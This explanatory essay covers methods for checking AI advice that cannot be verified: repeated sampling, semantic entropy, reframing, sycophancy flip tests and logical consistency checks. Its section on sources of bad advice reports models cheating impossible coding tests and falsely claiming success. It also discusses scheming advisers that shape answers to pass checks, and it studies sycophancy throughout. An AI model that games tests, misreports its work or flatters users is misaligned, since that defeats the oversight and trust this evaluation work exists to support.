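# Checking AI advice that cannot be verified: consistency tests, cross-examination and second models

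## Advice that cannot be verified, and what a passed check is worth

Some AI advice cannot be verified before anyone acts on it. Suppose a company that makes kitchen furniture asks a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether it should compete on price or on distinctiveness. The model recommends distinctiveness and gives sensible-sounding reasons. Nobody can verify that answer. The results will take years to arrive, and a recession or a new rival could affect them in the meantime. The company will follow only one strategy, so it will never see what the other would have earned. The owners may also disagree about what counts as success, if one wants the best return over five years and another wants to keep the factory open.

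This is uncheckable advice, meaning advice that nobody can show to be correct before having to act on it. The same obstacles arise outside business. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime, which no one can verify if the court keeps the suspect in jail. It also cites forecasts, whose answers do not exist yet, and legal decisions on which people disagree about what is right. Tomorrow's weather forecast is also uncheckable tonight, but by the weekend the forecaster can add several more results to a long record. The furniture maker's adviser has no comparable record on questions of this kind.

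When advice cannot be verified, an adviser can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona that tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on business dilemmas. Across 15,000 simulations, the models had to choose between two options, such as long-term or short-term growth, or technology that replaces workers or technology that assists them. The researchers reasoned that the choices would vary if the advice was based on the details of each situation, but mostly they did not. The seven models usually favored the same option, and in many cases they still did when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. The researchers attribute this to the training text, in which "augmentation" sounds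 progressive and "commoditization" (selling something that buyers see as interchangeable with rivals' goods) sounds dated.

If the right strategy depends on the company, an adviser that recommends the same strategy to nearly every company is wrong about some of them, although we cannot tell which ones from that result alone. This inference is an example of an indirect check, which tests the adviser or its answers without establishing the correct answer.

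### Why human review leaves a gap

A common argument holds that bad AI advice is not very dangerous, because a person decides whether to act on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, traces this argument to the "boxing" tradition in AI safety, which proposed to make a powerful AI safe by denying it any means of acting and letting it only answer questions. People could then ignore its answers. Eric Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* has an institutional version, in which planning teams generate alternatives and decision-makers compare them and choose. Both versions assume that evaluation is easier than generation, a premise that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, states in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. For example, a bug in a long program is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone names the input and the line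 where the program misbehaves.

Being free to ignore advice protects people only if they ignore the right pieces of it. A programmer can do that with the bug by running the program. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that people infer that checking is easier than solving from a biased sample of problems whose solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, it notes that writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Business strategy looks more like the halting problem than like the bug, because plenty of people could write the furniture maker a strategy in an afternoon, but none of them could show that it was the right one.

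*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but the distinction also applies to advice. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria on which experts reliably agree, while a fuzzy task lacks them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise (anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus), but others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on the same subject, describes a similar category of "conceptual" work, which people have to evaluate by thinking about it because they can't use experiments or formal proofs. Carlsmith includes futurism, philosophy and some political debate, and regards humanity's record in such fields as comparatively weak.

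The argument from human review weakens in a different way for each kind of uncheckable advice. A distant forecast can be checked, but only when it is too late to help. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) released a set of forecasting questions that resolves only in 2028. With an untried alternative, waiting never reveals how it would have turned out. Sciences recover from poor judgement through repeated trials, and Bowkis and colleagues observe that this works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. A company that picks one strategy once gets no repeated trials. When the dispute is about values, two reviewers could know every relevant fact and still give the same advice opposite marks.

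Even when a question has a known answer, people are unreliable at filtering out a model's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 safety-related questions with known answers, and took the most common answer among three raters as the committee's verdict. On the questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, were right 20.6% of the time. On the questions the model got right, committees that saw candidates were 7.3 points more accurate, so overall accuracy hardly changed and the drop was easy to miss. Raters also did poorly at choosing among alternatives, which is what Drexler pictures decision-makers doing. In two of the datasets, when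 the model's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. The comparison between conditions is observational, so the candidates may not account for the whole drop. A board of directors might do better than online raters, but its question would have no known answer to check against.

Training makes the reviewer's job harder. Developers train models partly on human approval, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes that remain therefore tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, reports that in hard-to-check work, the apparent quality of AI output seemed to be improving faster than its actual quality. The post is based mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6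 on unusually hard tasks. Its author gave about a 70% chance that the specific behaviours would largely fade within a year, but thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

Habit matters as well. Oberman models the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, $\varepsilon_t$, as something that use itself changes:

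$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly each message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. If both stay constant, reliance settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$. With $\eta = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the person ends up following the advice 83% of the time, however reliant they were at the start. The equation is, as Oberman says, "deliberately a caricature", but the everyday case behind it is familiar. A driver starts using an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, stops checking, and a year later could not reconstruct the route alone, despite having been free to ignore every instruction.

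Reading the advice still has value. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike counts it as an advantage that people can still read and understand what models produce, while conceding that hard fuzzy tasks have seen little progress. But the furniture maker can understand every word of a recommendation without knowing whether it is right.

### Testing the adviser instead

People had this problem with human experts long before they had it with machines. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who must choose between two experts and cannot assess what either of them claims. He argued that the novice can still be indirectly justified in trusting one over the other. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice may infer that the first has the better command of the subject,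 without being able to judge the technical premises. Goldman also listed other evidence the novice can use, including agreement among other experts, third parties' appraisals, evidence of interests and biases, and past track records. His warning that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because well-coached witnesses give them too, applies with some force to language models.

The indirect checks on an AI adviser adapt these ideas. In a framing check, the user asks the same question in forms that should not change the answer, and sees whether it changes. In a consistency check, the user asks logically related questions and tests whether the answers could all be right. In cross-examination, the user asks follow-up questions, each depending on earlier answers, to try to expose a contradiction. The user can also consult a second model, a separately trained AI system, by asking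 it the same question or having it review the first model's answer.

### Four sources of bad advice

How much these checks can do depends on why the advice is bad.

The least serious source of error is the random slip, a mistake that the model would probably not repeat on another run. A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. Asking again is often enough to expose a slip.

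A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats each time someone asks. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most likely answer to a question, drew 15 more with some randomness switched on, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A detection method that looks for disagreement among repeated answers did roughly as well as guessing on the self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse, because the repeated answers all agreed.

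A shared error is a wrong answer that several models give in common, and a second model that shares the error will confirm it. How often this happens seems to vary a great deal. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another company, made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That result is encouraging for trivia questions. The business dilemmas that Rogelberg describes look much less encouraging, because seven models leaned the same way. An overlap rate from one domain therefore can't be assumed to hold in the other without measuring it there.

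In deliberate deception, the adviser has a better answer, or has detected a flaw in the one it gives, and conceals it. The extreme case is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They also cite developers' figures for lesser cases, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The line between deception and honest error is blurry. The Redwood Research writer had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, yet found their output on very hard tasks often extremely misleading. The distinction matters for checking because an honest error passes a check by luck, whereas a deceptive adviser may have shaped its answer to pass. Carlsmith accordingly holds that scheming raises the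 standard an evaluation has to meet.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the furniture maker runs one of these checks and the advice passes. How much more should the company trust it? One rule answers this, and everything else about indirect checks rests on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in a convenient form, using odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

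$$\text{odds after the pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{advice right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{advice wrong})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely correct advice is to pass the check than wrong advice. Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests, where it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

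Suppose the company starts out 70% confident in its adviser, and right advice passes the check 95% of the time. Of 1,000 pieces of advice, 700 are right and 300 are wrong, and 665 of the right ones pass. If wrong advice passes 30% of the time, 90 wrong ones also pass, so 665 of the 755 passes are right and a pass raises the company's confidence from 70% to 88%. If wrong advice passes 90% of the time, 270 wrong ones pass and a pass raises confidence only to 71%, though the user sees the same result in both cases.

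| Wrong advice passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Trust after a pass | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 96% | 11% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 88% | 14% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 79% | 23% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 71% | 54% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 70% | 70% |

(Starting trust 70%; right advice passes 95% of the time.)

In the bottom row, right and wrong advice pass equally often, so a pass provides no evidence either way. If wrong advice passes more often than right advice, a pass is evidence against the advice. For example, if a deceptive adviser prepares so well that wrong advice passes 99% of the time, while honest advice passes 95% of the time, trust after a pass falls to 69%.

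How often wrong advice passes a check depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the check is asking again, and 300 of every thousand answers are wrong. If 150 of those are slips, a tenth of which pass, and 150 are self-consistent errors, all of which pass, then 55% of wrong advice passes, and a pass raises trust from 70% to 80%. Now suppose a better model makes only 30 slips per thousand answers but the same 150 self-consistent errors, which is roughly the pattern Tan and colleagues saw as models grew. Trust starts higher, at 82%, but 85% of wrong advice now passes, and a pass adds less than two points. The same check can therefore add much less trust as the adviser improves.

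The value of a passed check depends on how often wrong advice passes it, but nobody can measure that rate for advice that cannot be verified, because doing so requires knowing which advice is wrong. Researchers have to estimate the rate on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over. There is some support for that hope in forecasting, where Paleka and colleagues found that the consistency of a model's forecasts, which anyone can score immediately, correlates with their eventual accuracy. Combining several checks is harder, since multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if wrong advice does not tend to pass them all for the same reason.

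### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A contradiction is a different sort of evidence, because logic alone shows that something is wrong. Fluri and colleagues use the example of a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the cup, so the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. We can be sure of this without knowing anything about football or waiting for the final.

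The contradiction does not show which forecast is wrong. Trust in the table therefore drops after a failure but never reaches zero, because 35 of the 700 right answers fail when the adviser gets a neighbouring question wrong. A user who keeps whichever of two conflicting answers looks better has not fixed anything. A contradiction also proves an error only if the answers had to agree. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand, but allow that some might plausibly have described a different event, in which case two different answers could both be right.

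A pass has no such force. Fluri and colleagues compare their method to the search for bugs in software, where finding none does not mean that none exist. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, states the general condition as a "severity requirement": data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have found it false, or found a specific flaw in it, if there were one. Mayo belongs to a school of statistics that opposes Bayesian methods, but she and the Bayesians nearly agree on this point. A severe test is roughly one with a low number in the first column of the table.

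If the furniture maker asks the model "are you sure?", it learns almost nothing from a yes, because the model would probably say yes whether or not its advice was good. A better test is to describe a company whose customers care only about price and see whether the recommendation changes. A model that favours distinctiveness out of habit could well fail that test.

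## Asking the same question in different framings

Asking again is the easiest indirect check. If the furniture maker's owners ask once and the model recommends distinctiveness, they can't tell whether the recommendation depends on their company or on something irrelevant, such as chance, the phrasing, the order of the options or a hint about what they hoped to hear. A framing check varies those things one at a time.

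The company first writes the question neutrally, with all the relevant facts, and sends it to the model in ten fresh sessions. Any memory feature is switched off, because an earlier answer that the model can still see could influence the next one. The company then makes a single change to the question and runs the new version ten times as well.

| What the user changes | Fault this can expose | When a changed answer is harmless |
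|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same words, new session) | Randomness: the model has no settled answer | The choice is close, or the question has two readings |
| The wording | An answer that hangs on phrasing | The new wording asks something slightly different |
| The order of the options | A preference for a place in the list | The order carried information, such as a ranking |
| The asker's stated view | Flattery of the asker | The view came with evidence, or revealed what the asker wants |
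| A detail that should not matter | Reliance on an irrelevant cue | The detail matters after all |

The plain repeats come first because they show how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Suppose nine of ten sessions recommend distinctiveness with the original wording and seven of ten do with a new one. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear more than half the time, while a gap at least as large as nine to three would appear about one time in fifty. A user who tries each wording only once can't tell these two cases apart.

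### Measuring the spread of repeated answers

Agreement is harder to count when the model writes sentences than when it picks from a list, because ten answers can put one recommendation in ten different ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning instead of wording. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another run could easily produce something else. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, although the question stays the same.

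The method has three steps:

1. Ask the question several times with the model's randomness switched on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model can make this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

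Here $p_i$ is the share of the answers that fall in group $i$. (This version needs only the answers. Another uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and performs about as well.)

Say the furniture maker asks ten times how it should compete. Six answers recommend distinctive design, three recommend low prices and one recommends faster delivery. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

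$$0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 \approx 0.90$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, an even split between two recommendations would score 0.69, and ten different recommendations would score 2.30. If the company had compared exact wording instead, the ten answers would probably all have differed and scored 2.30, even if they all made the same recommendation.

Grouping the answers takes judgement. In one of the trials, the question was when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, although the difference probably didn't matter. The furniture maker would face the same problem if some answers said "distinctive design" and others said "distinctive design, but only in the premium range". Before reading the answers, it should decide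 which differences would change what it does.

Researchers measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers. The main tests used models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old.

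Answers may vary widely because the question is ambiguous and the model interpreted it differently in each session, not because the model is ignorant. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 30 business scenarios. When people resolved the ambiguities, the advice improved at every level of management, most of all in how well it followed the stated constraints. So if the ten answers vary widely, the user should first look for a missing fact. If they still vary after the user supplies it, the options may be about equally good.

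### Wrong answers that never change

Semantic entropy can only catch errors that vary from one answer to the next. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help when a model has learned a mistake from its training data, or when it systematically reasons badly or misleads the user. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that repeating a question measures a model's confidence in itself, and proposes bringing in other models.

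In the study by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy did roughly as well as guessing on self-consistent errors. Its AUROC for telling right answers from inconsistent errors was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and the questions, but it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

That collapse was almost inevitable, since an answer that never varies gets the best possible score. The results for the other detection methods are more informative because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that they will fail. When the researchers asked each model whether its own answer was true, AUROC fell from a range of 0.67–0.85 on inconsistent errors to 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones. Even classifiers trained on the models' internal activity lost accuracy. Self-consistent errors seem to resemble knowledge in that activity as well as in the model's output.

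*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how much ten matching answers should raise the user's trust. Members of a graduate computer science course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Ding then ran a smaller test on Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. If a question passes when at least 80% of its answers agree, the likelihood ratio of a pass is the odds of being right among the questions that pass divided by the odds of being right among all questions.

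| Model | Right overall | Right when it passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |

GPT-4.1 passed on 77% of the questions, and 48% of its passing answers were wrong. In both families, agreement predicted correctness less well for the most self-consistent model than for the mid-sized one. The ratios are rough, especially for Claude, and Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. But the ratios are low enough that ten identical answers from a strong model are weak evidence of correctness on hard questions.

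*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models which applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after controlling for medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes about it. A user choosing between models therefore shouldn't prefer one just because it is more consistent.

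### Rewording, reordering and stray details

Repeating a question in the same words does not reveal some faults, because every repeat contains the same trigger. If a model favours the first option in a list, it will favour that option in all ten sessions, and the user will see perfect agreement.

Ding tested for this by shuffling the options in 48 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. These drops are uncertain with so few questions. However, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content across the shuffles in only 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1's in 56%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

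With two options, the test is to swap their order. Suppose the furniture maker lists distinctiveness first and the model picks it nine times out of ten, then lists price first and the model picks price eight times out of ten. The model is mostly choosing whichever option comes first. If it usually picks distinctiveness in both orders, position doesn't explain the choice.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurements of the effects of rewording in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst version of each kind of change. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by only 0.38 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, but by 5.66 points for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning. Additions such as a persona or an emotional phrase lowered it by 1.56 and 4.75 points, respectively.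 Small blemishes such as typos and stray spaces reduced accuracy the most, by 6.49 and 9.32 points.

A fall in average accuracy understates how many answers change when questions are reworded, because some answers go from wrong to right and offset others that go from right to wrong. So Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in marks came from the same question getting different marks in different versions, rather than from some questions being harder than others. For the commercial models, this share was above a quarter. Some of it is ordinary randomness, since the researchers ran each version only once.

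The small drop in performance after paraphrasing may also make the models look a little better than they are. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers note that machine rewording may standardise the language and so make questions easier. A furniture maker who wants a demanding test could give a colleague the list of facts and ask them to write the question from scratch. The colleague's version needs to keep every fact that bears on the answer, because if it leaves out the company's debts, for example, a different recommendation may be correct.

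Changing an irrelevant detail works the same way. The user might alter the company's name or the writer's mood, or swap a job title to look for bias. The user has to be sure in advance that the detail is irrelevant, which can be hard to judge. Moving a factory to another town, for example, could change the right answer because wages and transport costs differ there.

### Hiding or flipping the asker's view

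Researchers call a model sycophantic when it bends its answers towards what the asker seems to think. To test for this, the furniture maker needs three versions of its question: one with no opinion, one stating that the writer believes low prices would work best, and one stating that the writer believes distinctiveness would. If the recommendation follows the stated belief both times, the company has learned little about which strategy would work better.

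In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested which phrasings make models more sycophantic. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and rewrote each one as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. They put every version to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded all the answers, including their own, for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults. Questions scored near zero, and statements of opinion scored 24 percentage points higher on average. Scores rose with the certainty the writer expressed, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

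Part of that gap comes from the design, since a bare question contains no opinion to agree with. Turning a statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, so people seeking advice do better to leave out their opinion than to ask the model to ignore it.

A user can also present the opinion as someone else's. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tests seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compares their independent judgements of a person's conduct or opinion with their replies to that person. Models that partly agreed with an opinion when judging it independently often agreed fully in the reply or took no position. A model therefore also fails the test, in a way that is easy to miss, if it criticises a plan that seems to be a stranger's but becomes vague when the plan is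 the user's own.

Models side with users more often when users argue for a view than when they ask for an opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) covers 13 models and 38 contested topics. On 50% of the topics, the median model sided with whichever view the user held when asked directly for its opinion. That figure rose to 78.9% when users argued their side. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21.1% to 86.8%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 5.3% to 7.9%. If a model agrees with the case for low prices in one session and the case against them in another, neither answer should count as advice.

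The same thing happens when a question has a right answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that, on questions about images, a wrong answer asserted in the prompt swayed GPT-5.4 Mini about 44% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 18% of the time. In business settings, Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave their four models flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the instructions, while others went along with them.

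An AI can change its answer for reasons other than flattery. If an owner writes "I would hate to run a discount business", good advice should take that preference into account. The flipped versions should therefore state beliefs about what will work, without wishes or new evidence.

It also helps to know whether the model would change its answer for a good reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much of what looks like flattery is an ordinary response to new information that gives the user's word too much weight. They added claims to factual questions and varied who made them. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it was also far less likely to adopt the same suggestion from a credible source such as a textbook (27% against 98%). For half of the questions, the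 model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion pointed to the right one.

Opus had therefore been almost as unresponsive to good information as to bare opinion. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect, making the models less responsive to reliable sources as well as to the user. The furniture maker can check for this stubbornness by asking a fourth version of its question that adds real evidence for the less favoured strategy, such as a survey showing that its customers buy mainly on price. Ideally, the survey affects the recommendation and the owner's hunch does not.

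Advice that fails the flip test can still be useful. In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that 62% of the considerations a chatbot raised supported the way the person was already leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made them more accurate where a right answer existed. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite. This probably happened because even a biased reply contained points that people had overlooked. The company can therefore compare the arguments in its flipped versions as well as the recommendations, since an argument that appears whichever strategy the owner favours probably has little to do with flattery.

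### Whether newer models are steadier

Newer models are more accurate, but not more consistent in every way that matters to a framing check. Rewording probably affects them less than it affected older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores differed by 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are only loosely comparable, because the tests and scoring methods differ, but the difference is very large.

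Steadiness under repetition is a more mixed blessing, and reasoning seems to be one cause. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else about them. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi computed the chance that two of them, picked at random, would be the same:

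$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many of them were the particular answer $a$. If a model is wrong five times and gives the same wrong answer four of those times, $C$ is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$.

With reasoning on, the share of questions that the models answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. But the remaining wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons, which makes them harder to catch by asking again. On one set of mathematics problems, agreement among the smaller model's wrong answers rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Some of the individual differences could be noise, and the ten comparisons are not fully independent. Still, the pattern held when Althoubi looked only at questions that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Tan and colleagues had seen self-consistent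 errors persist as models grew, and here the same problem appears with model size held fixed.

Reasoning helps less with messy input. Romanou and colleagues found that it corrected more than twice as many of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as it made wrong, but typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without reasoning.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are less sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, although the two newer models also did the grading. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit scored Opus 5.5 at 1.60 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, down from 1.77 for Opus 5. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini models got worse and then improved, scoring 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in 2.5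 and 1.48 in 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 30 decisions, each with opposite leanings, to 54 further models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend.

The choice of model seems to matter more than how new it is, but published rankings are a poor basis for choosing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on the test that mostly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least on the one that measures subtler ways of affirming the user as a person. The furniture maker would learn more by running the flipped versions of its own question, which takes a few minutes.

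## Testing whether answers to related questions fit together

A model can recommend distinctiveness regardless of the question's wording, the order of the options or the owner's hints, and still be wrong each time. Framing checks miss that error because they only detect answers that change. A consistency check may catch it by comparing the model's answers to related questions. Suppose the model gives distinctiveness a 70% chance of raising profits and a 75% chance of raising them by at least a fifth. Even if the model repeats both figures every time, they cannot both be right, because any rise of at least a fifth also counts as a rise.

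Fluri and colleagues put this kind of test in a general form. Call the questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the model's answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$. The user picks questions that stand in some relation $P$, chosen so that the true answers, whatever they are, must stand in a relation $Q$. The model is consistent if

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

In the World Cup example, $P$ is that a team must survive the group stage to win the cup, and $Q$ is that the team must be at least as likely to survive the group stage as to win the cup. True answers always satisfy $Q$, so if the model's answers violate it, at least one of them is wrong. The simplest case is a framing check, where the questions mean the same thing, so the answers should match.

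The method suits advice that can't be verified because the user doesn't need to know any of the answers. The user does have to be sure of $P$ and $Q$.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, so nobody can check its evaluation of a single position. But even a beginner can name pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after that move. Rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Giving each side the other's pieces also makes no difference. A position should also keep nearly the same value after the engine plays the move it rates best.

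Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on all four. Leela scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

| Change that should not matter | Positions tested | Score differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
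| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Few of the contradictions were large, but some of those were very large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the researchers played that move, Leela put Black's chances at 0%, because the move let White go for checkmate.

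Giving the engine eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

When contradictions are this rare, a few random tests will usually miss them. Twenty random rotations or reflections would have had about a 98% chance of showing no difference above 0.5. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters positions and keeps the ones with the biggest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling, but fewer small ones. The furniture maker should likewise ask about situations where the advice seems most likely to be inconsistent, such as a price war, instead of asking many easy questions.

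Language models contradicted themselves much more often than the chess engine Leela did. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. Its answers seriously violated Bayes' rule, which relates four probabilities, in 58.8% of cases. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

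### Putting a price on inconsistent forecasts

Small contradictions are normal. A forecaster may give a candidate a 48% chance of winning in one session and 50% in the next, which is no reason to discard it. Paleka and colleagues therefore used ten rules to measure how badly forecasts contradict each other. The table shows four of them, where $F$ is the forecast probability. The two right-hand columns show how strongly breaking each rule correlated with inaccuracy.

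| Rule | What must hold | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(A) + F(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | $F(A) \le F(B)$, if $A$ can't happen without $B$ | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | $F(A) \times F(B \mid A) = F(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | $F(A) = F(B)\,F(A \mid B) + (1-F(B))\,F(A \mid \text{not } B)$ | 0.20 | −0.11 |
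| All ten rules combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

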